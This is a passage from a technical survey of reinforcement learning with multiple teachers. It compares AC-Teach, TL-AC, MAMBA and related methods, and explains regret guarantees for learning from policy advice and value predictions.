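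AC-Teach was also tested on path following with two contradictory teachers. The midpoint teacher always moves toward the midpoint between the previous corner and the next one, and the endpoint teacher moves toward whichever of those two corners is nearer. An agent that follows only the midpoint teacher stops halfway, and one that follows only the endpoint teacher never leaves the corner it has just visited. To reach the next corner, the agent has to follow the midpoint teacher for about six steps, get past the middle, and then follow the endpoint teacher for about six more. AC-Teach learned this faster than the baselines and reached a higher final return.

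Another experiment paired a noisy full teacher with an adversarial one that moved away from the current goal. AC-Teach soon learned to ignore the adversary without advance warning about either teacher, because the adversary's actions were followed by less reward.

### Which parts of the method matter

Kurenkov and colleagues conclude from their ablations that AC-Teach needs all its components to work well across tasks, though no single task needed all of them. Commitment helped only in the two robot tasks, pick and place and hook sweep, while the behaviour-policy target was important only in path following. They suggest that commitment matters when a wrong switch can push the cube out of place, and that the target matters when there is little randomness to vary the data.

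AC-Teach's commitment rule is mainly meant to handle contradictory advice, but the test with contradictory teachers used the one task in which commitment brought no benefit. The ablations compare tasks, not teacher sets, so they don't show whether commitment helped with the midpoint and endpoint teachers. It may have helped, or the critic's state-by-state estimates may have been enough on their own.

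The sensitivity tests have a similar weakness. AC-Teach worked with a wide range of values for β and ψ, but these tests also used path following, where the commitment rule hardly matters. Performance was very sensitive to τ, a precision setting for the dropout critic that affects both the critic's training and the estimated probability p. The calculation of p adds 1/τ to the variance of each action's value, which is 0.1 at the reported τ = 10. At that setting, a new candidate can replace a policy that has only just taken control if its estimated value is at least 0.11 higher. A smaller τ would require a larger gap. Applying AC-Teach to a task with much larger or smaller rewards would probably require retuning τ.

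### Simulation, hand-written teachers and an untrained critic

All these experiments were simulated, with programs as teachers. The programs answered at every step and did not change during training. A person could not easily give that much advice. The 2019 paper names physical robots as a next step. It gives no bound on how much a bad set of teachers can harm the learner.

Hu and colleagues have since used a critic to choose between proposed actions on physical robots. Their single teacher is a behaviour-cloned policy, and the agent executes either its own action or the teacher's, whichever has the higher estimated value. On a cloth-hanging task, their method did 2.4 times as well as the next-best reinforcement learning method. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports success rates of 85–100% on real robots with 10 to 50 demonstrations. But the method also uses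 the teacher at test time, whereas an AC-Teach learner must act without one.

Hu and colleagues also tried a version that samples between the two proposals instead of always taking the better one. Sampling helped when the agent received exact state measurements but was unnecessary with camera images. This may be because each update to an image network also changes its estimates for many other situations, which adds enough randomness to escape the trap.

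Every method of this kind depends on a critic that starts with random weights, so the critic's early choices among teachers have no basis. AC-Teach limits the damage by switching rarely at first. Hu and colleagues fill the replay buffer with successful human demonstrations before training begins. *IOB* (2023), which uses a critic to choose among policies learned on other tasks, waits 250,000 steps before following the critic's choices. When it began following them in an object-pushing test, a reaching policy was the most useful, since the arm has to reach the object before it can push it. IOB chose the older policies less and less often as the learner improved.

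### A separate network to choose the teacher

In *Two-Level Actor-Critic Using Multiple Teachers*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2023) train a network to decide who should act. Their method, TL-AC, has a high-level policy that uses the state to choose among the teachers and the learner, and a low-level policy that is the learner itself. Both levels share one critic, which estimates the value V(s) of each state. After each step, the method estimates the advantage of the executed action as r + γV(s′) − V(s). If this is positive, the high-level policy becomes more likely to choose that teacher in similar states, and the low-level policy becomes more likely to take that action. The learner therefore imitates its teachers in proportion to how well their actions turned out. TL-AC can change teachers at every step and has no commitment rule. Zhang and colleagues argue that staying with one teacher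 is unsuitable when different teachers are useful in different parts of a task.

In pick and place, the high-level policy learned to match teachers to states. It chose the pick controller most often while the gripper was empty and came to prefer the place controller while the gripper held the box. This dependence on the state was essential. Zhang and colleagues also tried picking one teacher for each episode based on past returns, and this performed poorly. In Mesto and Cruz's grid world, the learner followed the teacher with the highest running total of reward, whatever the state, yet 93.16% of the time it chose the teacher with the smallest reward for reaching the goal. They attribute this to early step penalties, which dominate the totals before the learner has had much success.

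Zhang and colleagues compared TL-AC with AC-Teach, using the original code for AC-Teach. The numbers below are each method's improvement over the initial performance of an agent without teachers in pick and place. For comparison, the average return was −5.83 for the full controller, −10.82 for their noisy version of it and −20.62 for random actions.

| Teachers | TL-AC, initial gain | AC-Teach, initial gain | Better later in training |
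|---|---|---|---|
| Three good | 13.59 | 10.60 | Similar |
| Three noisy | 7.79 | 10.72 | AC-Teach |
| One optimal | 6.59 | 10.49 | TL-AC |
| One optimal, four random | 1.75 | 9.10 | TL-AC |
| Pick only | 0.21 | 9.62 | AC-Teach |
| Place only | 0.36 | 9.59 | AC-Teach |
| Pick and place | 2.72 | 9.58 | TL-AC |

AC-Teach started well with every set but improved little afterwards and did not become near-optimal even with both controllers. This seems to conflict with the original finding that its learner beat the full teacher. Different measurements may explain part of the discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues reported rewards during training, when AC-Teach still executes teachers' actions, while Kurenkov and colleagues tested the learner alone. In path following, AC-Teach did better in those tests than it had during training. The comparison also used only three seeds for AC-Teach and five for TL-AC.

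AC-Teach did worst in Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forwards. With an optimal teacher that scored 1,928 on average, AC-Teach scored below 200 after 700,000 steps, and an agent without any teachers did better. But that agent used a different learning algorithm, so the cause may be AC-Teach's own algorithm, DDPG, rather than the way it picks teachers.

The two methods differ most clearly when the teachers cover only part of the task. In pick and place, TL-AC failed with either controller alone, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its simple underlying learner, which could not learn the missing half by itself. The ranking was reversed in an easier grid world, where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a target in the next room. With a teacher that gave good advice only in the first room, TL-AC gradually learned the whole task and AC-Teach did not.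 When the teacher gave good advice only in the second room, both methods failed, because its random advice in the first room kept the agent from getting through the door.

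## What bad advice costs: two regret guarantees

AC-Teach has no proven limit on the harm that bad teachers can do, but some simpler algorithms have one. These limits are on regret, the total reward that the agent fails to earn while it learns. A 2013 result bounds the regret from finding the best teacher in a set, and a 2021 result bounds the regret from relying on predictions that may be wrong.

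### Speed, final return and regret

Researchers can test whether a teacher helps by comparing learners trained with and without it, either on the number of steps they need to reach a given return or on their returns at the end of training. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) surveys these and other measures.

A teacher can speed up learning but lower the final return. Suppose the best possible return is 0.9 per episode. Without a teacher, a learner gets a return of 0 for 1,000 episodes and 0.9 in every episode after that. With a teacher, it gets 0 for only 200 episodes but then stays at 0.85, because it has copied one of the teacher's mistakes.

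Regret takes account of both effects. If the learner uses policy πₖ in episode k, its regret after K episodes is

Regret(K) = Σₖ [V*(s₁) − V^πₖ(s₁)],

where the sum runs from k = 1 to K. In the example, the learner without a teacher accumulates a regret of 900 and then no more. The learner with a teacher has a regret of 180 after 200 episodes and adds 0.05 in each later one. Its total is lower until episode 14,600 and higher from then on, so the value of the teacher depends on how long the agent will run.

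The learner never stops losing reward if regret grows in proportion to K, but if regret grows more slowly, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a policy drawn at random from those the learner used is then close to optimal. With a regret of 10√K, for example, such a policy falls short of the optimum by 0.1 on average after 10,000 episodes and by 0.01 after a million.

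### Negative transfer in a grid of rooms

Negative transfer occurs when a teacher leaves the learner slower or worse off. An early measured case comes from policy reuse, in which the teachers are policies the agent learned on earlier tasks. Fernández and Veloso (2005), in *Exploration and Policy Reuse*, simulated a robot in an office of 24 by 21 cells. Each task had its goal in a different place, and the robot received a reward of 1 if it reached it within 100 steps. The robot started each episode by following an old policy. The probability of following that policy fell by 5% at each step, and otherwise the robot followed the new policy or moved at random.

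The results depended on which old policy the robot reused. In the 2006 version of the experiment, which Fernández and Veloso describe in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, reusing a policy for a goal in the same room raised the average discounted return to about 0.2 within 400 episodes. That return corresponds to reaching the goal in about 31 steps every time. With policies for very different goals, the average stayed below 0.05 over 2,000 episodes. A robot that had no old policy and always took the action it rated highest averaged almost 0.1.

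All these policies were optimal for their own tasks, so the harm came from applying them to the wrong task. In the 2005 report, tests of the learner alone show that the damage was mostly temporary. After 2,000 episodes, learners with unsuitable teachers did about as well as those with no teacher. But the time they took to find a path to the goal varied widely between runs, and they earned very little until then.

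The obvious remedy is to measure how useful each old policy is and drop the useless ones. PRQ-Learning chooses one policy per episode, either an old one or the new one, and increasingly favours those that have earned more reward. *Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning* (Fernández and Veloso, 2013) tested it with three unsuitable policies. It learned about as fast as the purely greedy robot without teachers, so it had identified the old policies as useless, but it was slower than the best method without teachers, which explored more at the start. *Clustering Markov Decision Processes For Continual Transfer* (2013) formally states the aim that an algorithm should avoid negative transfer and reuse a good policy if there is one.

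### Trying whole policies and discarding them

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2013) proves a regret guarantee for RLPA, an algorithm that chooses among m fixed teachers. The agent acts for T steps, with no episodes, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The goal is a high average reward. RLPA runs one teacher at a time and records its average reward.

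Short runs can mislead, because a good teacher may inherit a bad situation from the previous one. RLPA therefore needs a number H, called the span, which measures how much more total reward the best teacher would collect from a favourable starting state than from an unfavourable one. The true span is unknown, so the algorithm works with a guess, Ĥ. It gives each teacher an optimistic score:

average reward so far + (Ĥ + 1)√(48 log(2t/δ)/n) + ĤK/n

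Here t is the current step, n is the number of steps the teacher has run, K is the number of separate runs, and δ sets the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The second term allows for chance and the third for bad starting states. RLPA runs the teacher with the highest score. The agent earns a high reward if that teacher is good. Otherwise, the new data lower the teacher's score.

A run normally continues until the teacher's total number of steps has doubled, which keeps the number of switches small. RLPA ends the run early and discards the teacher if the rewards are too low to be consistent with the teacher's record. If Ĥ is too small, RLPA underestimates the effect of bad starting states and may discard the best teacher. It therefore works in trials, each twice as long as the one before, and starts every trial with a larger Ĥ and all the teachers back in the set.

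Azar and colleagues define regret as the gap between the agent's total reward over T steps and Tμ⁺, where μ⁺ is the average reward per step of the best of the m teachers. They prove that, with high probability, the regret is at most of order √(Tm), apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term proportional to m. Having four times as many teachers doubles the √(Tm) term, and running for four times as many steps halves that term's contribution to the average loss per step.

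If the best teacher beats every other by at least Γ in average reward, a second theorem gives an expected regret of order m log(T)/Γ, which grows much more slowly with T than the first bound. Teachers of nearly equal quality take a long time to tell apart, but following the slightly worse one reduces average reward only slightly.

The number of states does not appear in these bounds because RLPA doesn't learn about individual states. It estimates one average per teacher, which takes no more data in a large world than in a small one with the same span. UCRL2, a standard algorithm that learns without teachers, estimates what every action does in every state, and its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. Azar and colleagues tested both algorithms in grid worlds of different sizes for 100,000 steps. RLPA's regret stayed nearly constant as the grid grew, while UCRL2's rose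 close to the maximum.

The bound's constants are too large for it to predict such results. With four teachers and 95% confidence, the bound falls below T, the largest regret possible, only after about 50 million steps. It is therefore useful for showing how regret grows, while the experiment is better evidence of its size. But one of the experiment's four teachers was optimal for the grid, so the experiment does not show what happens when all the teachers are poor.

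### A guarantee that a learner can meet by doing nothing

This benchmark leaves out what the teachers could achieve together, as the two-teacher corridor shows. Suppose the agent returns to state 0 every 20 steps, so that each teacher has a single long-run average reward. Neither teacher reaches the goal alone, so μ⁺ = 0, and an agent that stands still forever has zero regret.

An agent that followed A to state 3 and then B would reach the goal in six steps and collect a reward on each of the other 14, for an average of 0.7 per step. Over 100,000 steps, the agent that stands still therefore gives up 70,000 in reward. This loss doesn't count as regret against the best single teacher, but it would against a benchmark that compares the teachers state by state.

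RLPA suffers an additional loss of T(μ* − μ⁺) relative to the optimal policy, whose average reward is μ*. This loss grows in proportion to T, so if the teachers are poor and the task is long, the agent would do better to ignore them and learn from scratch. Azar and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ask whether one algorithm could benefit from good advice and still find the optimal policy when the advice is bad.

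### Predictions of value, and which errors matter

Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, prove a guarantee of this kind for a different form of advice. Before training, the learner receives a prediction Q̃(s, a) of Q*(s, a) for every state and action at every step of the episode. Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The predictions could come from an imperfect simulator, an earlier clinical trial or a related task.

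An error in a prediction does more harm in one direction than in the other. If the prediction for a bad action is too high, the learner tries the action and finds out. If the prediction for the best action is too low, the learner may never try it. Golowich and Moitra therefore call the predictions a distillation of Q* if they never undervalue the best action in any state. In an ε-approximate distillation, every state has some action for which

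(V*(s) − Q*(s, a)) + max(Q*(s, a) − Q̃(s, a), 0) ≤ ε.

The first term is what the agent loses by choosing a instead of the best action, and the second is the amount by which the prediction undervalues a.

For example, suppose moving right is worth 0.7 and moving left 0.5. Predictions of 0.7 for right and 0.9 for left are a perfect distillation, even though they rank the worse action first. Predictions of 0.4 for right and 0.5 for left are a 0.2-approximate distillation. Left is worth 0.2 less than right and its prediction is correct, so its sum is 0.2. Right is the better action, but its prediction is off by 0.3, so its sum is 0.3.

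Predicting an enormous value for every action would also count as a distillation, so meeting the definition doesn't guarantee good advice. The regret bound also depends on the fooling set F. With exact distillation, F consists mainly of suboptimal actions whose predicted values are at least as high as the true value of the best action, and the learner has to try these to rule them out. If every prediction is enormous, F contains every action, so the advice doesn't spare the learner from trying any of them.

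One of Golowich and Moitra's examples shows why counting wrong predictions would be misleading. Suppose one of 100 actions is slightly better than the other 99, which are all equal. If the predictions give all 100 the lower value, only one prediction is wrong, but the learner can't tell from them which action is best. If the one wrong prediction instead overvalues a bad action, the learner only has to rule out that action, and its regret bound is about 100 times smaller.

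### The price of trusting the predictions

The algorithm, QLearningPreds, has a setting λ between 0 and 1 that controls how much it explores before it relies on the predictions. For example, in a problem with a single state and A actions, the learner mostly ignores the advice for the first λT steps and tries whichever action could still be the best. After that, it moves any prediction that contradicts the data to the nearest value consistent with the data, then chooses the action with the highest prediction.

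A rough calculation gives the size of both bounds. With λT steps of exploration, each action gets about λT/A trials, which leaves an uncertainty of about √(A/(λT)) in its value. Bad predictions can exploit that uncertainty at every later step, so the total loss can reach

T × √(A/(λT)) = √(TA/λ).

If the predictions are good and F is empty, the learner pays only for the exploration, which costs about √(λTA).

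This example uses A = 10 and T = 1,000,000, ignores constants and logarithms, and treats the bounds as the actual regret. The last column of the table shows how likely the predictions must be to be good for using them and learning alone to have the same expected regret.

| λ | Steps of exploration | Bound, good predictions | Bound, arbitrary predictions | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
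| 1 | 1,000,000 | 3,162 | 3,162 | – |
| 0.25 | 250,000 | 1,581 | 6,325 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 316 | 31,623 | 91% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 32 | 316,228 | 99% |

The full result covers tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. (H is now the length of an episode and no longer the span.) For arbitrary predictions, Golowich and Moitra prove a regret of order

√(TSAH¹⁰/λ).

If the predictions are a distillation, the regret is of order

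√(λTSAH¹⁰) + √(|F|TH⁵),

where |F| is the size of the fooling set. The trade is the same as with one state. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the worst-case bound by 10 and divides the first term of the good-case bound by 10. The second term doesn't change, so a small λ is of little use when many bad actions have inflated predictions. In another version of the algorithm, the user sets the acceptable worst-case regret directly instead of choosing λ.

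Regret against the optimal policy grows only as √T whatever the predictions, so the learner must eventually find the optimal policy. If an engineer predicted each action's value in the corridor by assuming that the better of the two teachers takes over afterwards, every prediction in states 0 and 1 would be zero, although moving right is worth 14 to an agent that goes straight to the goal. These predictions are far from a distillation, so only the worst-case bound applies. QLearningPreds would still eventually learn the route to the goal, but RLPA could meet its guarantee without learning it.

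But the worst-case bound may take a very long time to become useful. In a corridor with seven states, three actions and episodes of 20 steps, the bound with λ = 0.01 falls below the largest possible regret after about 2 × 10¹⁶ steps. The best general bound without advice, which is of order √(H²SAT), does so after 8,400 steps. Much of this difference comes from the factor H¹⁰. Golowich and Moitra did not try to make the dependence on H small, so the algorithm may do far better in practice. But their proof does not rule out bad predictions slowing learning by a large factor in long tasks.

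### What results from 2025 and 2026 add

RLPA's bound grows with the number of teachers because each run gives information about only one of them. Azar and colleagues suggested using each reward to update every teacher that would have taken the same action, but warned that the estimates might then fail to converge. *Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies* (Zhang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) shows how much sharing data can help when one policy's data reveal how another would have performed. For example, a shop that stocks 50 units and records its sales can work out exactly what it would have sold with any smaller stock.

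Their bound replaces the number of policies with a width w, the number of policies the agent must run to evaluate all the others. In the shop, w is 1 however many stock levels the owner considers. They also prove a lower bound that nearly matches, so the dependence on w is unavoidable. They still measure regret against the best policy in the class, and the loss from a poor class still grows in proportion to T.

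Other work confirms that good advice may not help a learner that cannot tell it is good. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, starting from imperfect predictions of value can be as hard as starting from nothing. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) similarly finds that even recordings of the optimal policy may not improve the order of the regret, because the learner doesn't know that the policy is optimal and has to test the alternatives. Recordings that cover the alternatives help more, halving the regret bound when there are three times as many recorded episodes as new ones.

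With recorded data, protection against bad advice can cost less than it does in Golowich and Moitra's result. The algorithm in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) uses old data from an environment that may differ from the present one. For each state and action, it reduces the regret bound by up to

N·Δ·(1 − Hν/Δ)²,

where N is the number of old records, Δ is the loss from taking that action and ν measures the difference between the environments. With N = 1,000, Δ = 0.2 and Hν = 0.1, the saving is 50. If Hν is as large as Δ, the algorithm ignores the records, and its bound is the same as that of a standard method without them. It can avoid a trade like λ because the analysis includes the amount of old data and the size of the shift, while a bare prediction comes with neither.

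### Large state spaces, irreversible mistakes and false rewards

RLPA limits the loss from picking the wrong teacher, and this limit does not depend on the number of states, but it does not help when all the teachers are poor. QLearningPreds covers that case too, but it requires the learner to visit every relevant state many times. This is realistic in a corridor but impossible for a robot that sees through a camera, because almost every image is new. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) relaxes the requirement for one class of large problems, in which a limited number of parameters describe how the world responds to actions. Its algorithm provably does no worse with uninformative old data than with no old data.

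Both guarantees also assume that the agent can recover from its experiments. In Golowich and Moitra's setting, every episode starts over. RLPA needs a best teacher whose long-run average reward is the same from every state, which rules out a task where another teacher can permanently push the cube off the table.

Some newer methods instead limit the loss from each decision about whether to ask for advice. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026), an agent consults a language model only if the expected benefit, minus a margin for error, is at least the cost of the call. If the margin is valid, no call costs more than it is worth, and the agent loses less than twice the margin whenever it wrongly declines to ask. This guarantee does not bound the regret over a whole training run, because advice given early can change what the agent learns later.

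The most important assumption behind both regret guarantees is that the reward is correct. RLPA discards a teacher when following it yields low rewards, and QLearningPreds corrects a prediction when the observed returns contradict it. If the rewards came from the teacher, both algorithms would still meet their bounds, but regret would measure lost approval from the teacher. For example, a pick controller that closes the gripper too early would count all its attempts as successes if it also scored them. Without any reward, the harm from a noisy teacher can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

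## MAMBA: competing with the best teacher in each state

An agent that stands still in the corridor has zero regret against the best single teacher, so that benchmark is too weak when teachers are good in different places. With only one teacher, the obvious target is that teacher's return, and much of the field still works this way. The review *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), for example, found that most studies build their data from a single expert. When several teachers disagree, Cheng and colleagues propose that the target in each state be the value of whichever teacher would do best from there. Their algorithm, MAMBA (Max-aggregation of Multiple Baselines), trains a learner to match or exceed that target.

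### Two equally poor teachers

In the MAMBA paper's example, an agent chooses left or right three times and receives a reward at the end. One teacher always goes left and the other always goes right, and each earns 0.5. Left-right-left earns 1, right-left-left earns 0.75 and left-right-right earns 0.7. The other three paths earn nothing.

Mixing the teachers in fixed proportions works badly here. An agent that tosses a coin at each choice to decide which teacher to follow takes all eight paths equally often and earns 0.43 on average, less than either teacher. Multiplying the teachers' action probabilities is no better, because each action has probability zero under one teacher, so both products are zero.

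The two teachers have the same return, so picking the one with the higher return also doesn't help. Copying either teacher gives a return of 0.5, while switching between them twice gives 1.

A learner can also improve on its chosen teacher by taking the action with the highest advantage over that teacher's values. In this example, improving on the left-going teacher gives 0.75 and improving on the right-going one gives 1. But the teachers' returns are equal, so the learner can't tell from them which teacher is better to start from.

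### The max-aggregated baseline

Let Vᵏ(s) be the value of following teacher k from state s to the end. The max-aggregated baseline is the highest of these values:

f^max(s) = maxₖ Vᵏ(s)

It is 0.5 at the start of the example. It rises to 0.7 after a move to the left, because the right-going teacher would earn that much from there, and to 0.75 after a move to the right.

Cheng and colleagues consider two policies based on these values. The max-following policy lets the teacher with the highest value in the current state choose the action. The max-aggregation policy looks one step ahead and takes the action with the highest advantage over the baseline:

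A^max(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[f^max(s′)] − f^max(s)

Both policies are at least as good as every teacher in every state. The proof uses the performance difference lemma, which holds for any function f that is zero once the task has ended. Suppose a policy π acts for T steps without discounting, and add up the advantages A^f of its actions. Every f(sₜ) after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave the total reward minus f(s₀):

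V^π(s₀) − f(s₀) = E[A^f(s₀, a₀) + A^f(s₁, a₁) + … + A^f(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})]

If the policy's expected advantage is never negative, its value is therefore at least f in every state.

It remains to check this condition. Suppose teacher 1 has the highest value in state s, so that f^max(s) = V¹(s). Wherever its action leads, f^max(s′) is at least V¹(s′). The expected advantage of following teacher 1 for one step is therefore at least

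E[r + V¹(s′)] − V¹(s) = 0.

This covers max-following. Max-aggregation takes the action with the highest advantage, so its advantage cannot be negative either.

*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes a similar idea from planning, called Parallel Rollout, which Chang, Givan and Chong published in 2004. After each possible action, it simulates several policies and scores that action by the best result. It works well when different policies are good in different regions. Parallel Rollout needs a simulator and repeats this work at every decision, while MAMBA trains a learner that can act alone after training.

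### When each policy is the better one

If one teacher is best in every state, max-following merely copies it, while max-aggregation improves on it. In other cases either policy can win. Cheng and colleagues show this by changing a few rewards in their example:

| Path or policy | Original rewards | First variant | Second variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-left-left (left-going teacher) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
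| Right-right-right (right-going teacher) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Left-right-left | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Left-right-right | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Right-left-left | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| **Max-following earns** | 1.00 or 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| **Max-aggregation earns** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

In the first variant, max-following starts on the left because the left-going teacher has the higher value, and then finds the best path. Max-aggregation compares 0.70 after a left move with 0.75 after a right move, goes right, and can no longer reach the best path. In the second variant, both comparisons are reversed, so max-following goes right and max-aggregation goes left. Neither policy is reliable, because f^max is computed as if one teacher will finish the episode, whereas both policies choose again at every step. With the original rewards, the teachers' values are tied at the start, and max-following's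 return depends on how it breaks the tie.

Cheng and colleagues chose max-aggregation as MAMBA's target, partly because the learner then doesn't need to see the teachers' actions. But as one reviewer of their paper pointed out, max-aggregation requires the teachers' values in each state, while max-following requires only knowing which teacher is best there.

### How MAMBA trains the learner

The teachers' values are unknown at the start, so MAMBA estimates them while it trains the learner. Each teacher first runs some complete episodes, which give a rough estimate of its value function. Each round of training then has three steps:

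1. The learner hands over to a randomly chosen teacher at a random moment, and the rewards that follow train a separate value network for that teacher.
2. The learner runs another episode alone. In each state it visits, MAMBA takes the highest of the teachers' estimated values as its estimate of f^max.
3. MAMBA calculates the advantage of each of the learner's actions over this baseline, makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and makes the others less likely.

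If there were only one teacher, the rewards after a handover would be an unbiased sample of the baseline. But the best of several teachers in a given state isn't known in advance, so MAMBA has to learn every teacher's value function and compare them.

Taking the highest estimate also favours overestimates. Suppose eight teachers all have a true value of 0 in some state, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 1.42, compared with 0.56 for two teachers. Adding teachers can raise the true baseline, but it also requires more accurate estimates.

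### A dial from imitation to reinforcement learning

Looking only one step ahead limits how far the learner can surpass its teachers. MAMBA therefore gives each action credit for later advantages too, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

A_λ(sₜ, aₜ) = A(sₜ, aₜ) + λA(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + λ²A(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …

With λ = 0, only the first term remains, so MAMBA scores each action as if the best teacher took over immediately afterwards. This is imitation learning, although it uses rewards. With λ = 1, the baseline terms cancel as they did in the proof, leaving the learner's own total reward minus f^max(sₜ). This is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the teachers used only to reduce noise.

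Values of λ between 0 and 1 correspond to a learner that takes an average of 1/(1 − λ) steps itself before the imagined handover to a teacher, or ten steps at λ = 0.9. A larger λ makes the learner less dependent on the teachers and on errors in their estimated values, but each update then depends on more random events, so learning needs more data.

### What the guarantee covers

Cheng and colleagues prove that after N rounds, the expected return of the best policy found so far is at least

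E[f^max(s₀)] + Δ − ε − O(β + √(ν/N)).

The first term is the baseline averaged over starting states. Δ, which is never negative, measures how much the max-aggregation policy's actions improve on the baseline in the states the learner visits. ε is the loss that results when the learner's network cannot represent that policy exactly, and is zero when it can.

The remaining terms come from errors in the updates. β is the bias caused by wrong estimates of f^max, and ν is the variance. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the variance term but does not reduce β unless the value estimates also improve. Both β and ν generally grow with the length of the task. A learner with poor value estimates can therefore perform worse than the baseline, and even worse than its best teacher.

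This version of the theorem is for λ = 0. With a larger λ the same bound holds, except that ε can become negative, which raises the guaranteed return. This is possible because max-aggregation may not be the best policy over several steps. The theorem also assumes that the update rule has low regret on the sequence of training problems, which is a strong assumption for a neural network.

### What weaker teachers added

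Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA on four simulated control tasks. The teachers were partly trained neural networks:

| Task | What the learner controls | Numbers that describe the state | Teachers available | Best and worst teachers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | A cart that balances a pole | 4 | 8 | 87 and 9 |
| DoubleInvertedPendulum | A cart that balances two linked poles | 8 | 8 | 4,244 and 2,440 |
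| HalfCheetah | A two-legged runner | 17 | 4 | 1,726 and 1,395 |
| Ant | A four-legged walker | 111 | 4 | 1,051 and 776 |

The experiments compared MAMBA with two baselines, a policy gradient method without teachers and AggreVaTeD, which improves on a single teacher and is the same as MAMBA with one teacher and λ = 0. The reported results are medians over eight random seeds for each method.

In CartPole, AggreVaTeD learned faster than the method without teachers and far surpassed its teacher, but it never reached the best possible score. MAMBA with λ = 0.9 reached a higher score with the same teacher. The intermediate setting λ = 0.5 gave the worst result of all, so performance does not improve steadily as λ increases.

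With λ = 0.9, MAMBA clearly outperformed both baselines in all four tasks, even with a single teacher. Adding teachers that were strictly worse than the first usually improved performance further. A teacher with a low overall score can still have the highest value in some states, which raises the baseline in those states.

The benefit was smaller in the tasks with more complex states. In CartPole, for instance, the learner had only four episodes per round for estimating the teachers' values, so each of eight teachers would receive one episode every two rounds on average. Cheng and colleagues also tried a better group of teachers in CartPole and DoubleInvertedPendulum, and adding too many of them made MAMBA worse.

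Another experiment presented the CartPole teachers in random order. With only one teacher, which could be very poor, MAMBA learned more slowly than the method without teachers. With several, it learned much faster, because a larger set was more likely to include a reasonable teacher. This is a good reason to include more than one teacher when an engineer cannot rank them in advance.

Some of MAMBA's advantage may have other causes. In the two easier tasks, each teacher supplied 16 complete episodes before training, so a learner with eight teachers received 128 episodes and a learner with one received 16. One of the paper's reviewers raised the related concern that more teachers give the learner more data for scaling its inputs. In HalfCheetah and Ant, the imitation methods also started from a behaviour clone of the best teacher, while the method without teachers did not.

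It is also unclear how poor the teachers can be. Cheng and colleagues say the teachers need some meaningful behaviour and can't all act uniformly at random. If every teacher fails from every state, the baseline is flat and doesn't indicate which action is better.

### Why the corridor's first half earns no credit

In the corridor, that problem occurs even though the two teachers together know the whole route. Neither would reach the goal alone from states 0 to 2, so f^max is zero there:

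| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f^max | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Advantage of moving right (λ = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the start of an episode, the max-aggregated baseline is therefore no harder to match than the best single teacher. It leaves out any gain from switching between teachers later.

The max-aggregation policy moves right in state 2 because one step takes it to a state from which B can reach the goal. In states 0 and 1, every action has an advantage of zero, so the policy loses A's information about the route. Under max-following, A and B tie in all three states. If max-following always breaks ties in favour of A, it reaches the goal in six steps, but if it favours B, it never leaves state 0.

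Estimated values are seldom equal, so small errors would determine which teacher has the higher estimate. If the errors are independent and equally likely to favour either teacher, A has the higher estimate in all three states one time in eight. In the other seven cases, the agent stops at state 0 or goes back and forth before state 3.

Setting λ above zero helps only after the learner has reached state 3 by itself. With λ = 0.9 and the corridor's discount of 0.9, the learner's first step to the right then receives a credit of (0.9 × 0.9)² × 0.73, or about 0.48. The learner can easily discover three steps by chance, but if the first half were the 20-step combination lock, it would have to open the lock by chance too, even with a teacher who knew the combination.

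Cheng and colleagues describe AC-Teach as a Bayesian counterpart of MAMBA, but only AC-Teach's critic accounts for later switches between teachers. Value can therefore spread back through states 2, 1 and 0 once the agent has reached the goal a few times. MAMBA's baseline stays at zero in those states no matter how much data it collects, because it uses the value of each teacher acting alone. An extra reward for getting closer to the goal would also solve the problem, since A would then have a higher value than B in the first half.

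### Choosing which teacher to sample

MAMBA spends as many episodes on its worst teacher as on its best. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, introduced MAPS, which chooses the teacher more carefully at each handover. In a task with H steps and a small number of distinct states, it picks the teacher with the highest

V̂ᵏ(s) + √(2H² log(2/δ) / Nₖ(s)).

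V̂ᵏ(s) is the estimated value and Nₖ(s) is the number of times teacher k has taken over in that state. The second term allows for chance, as in RLPA's score, and δ is again the accepted risk of error. In continuous tasks, MAPS trains several value networks per teacher and replaces the second term with a measure of their disagreement.

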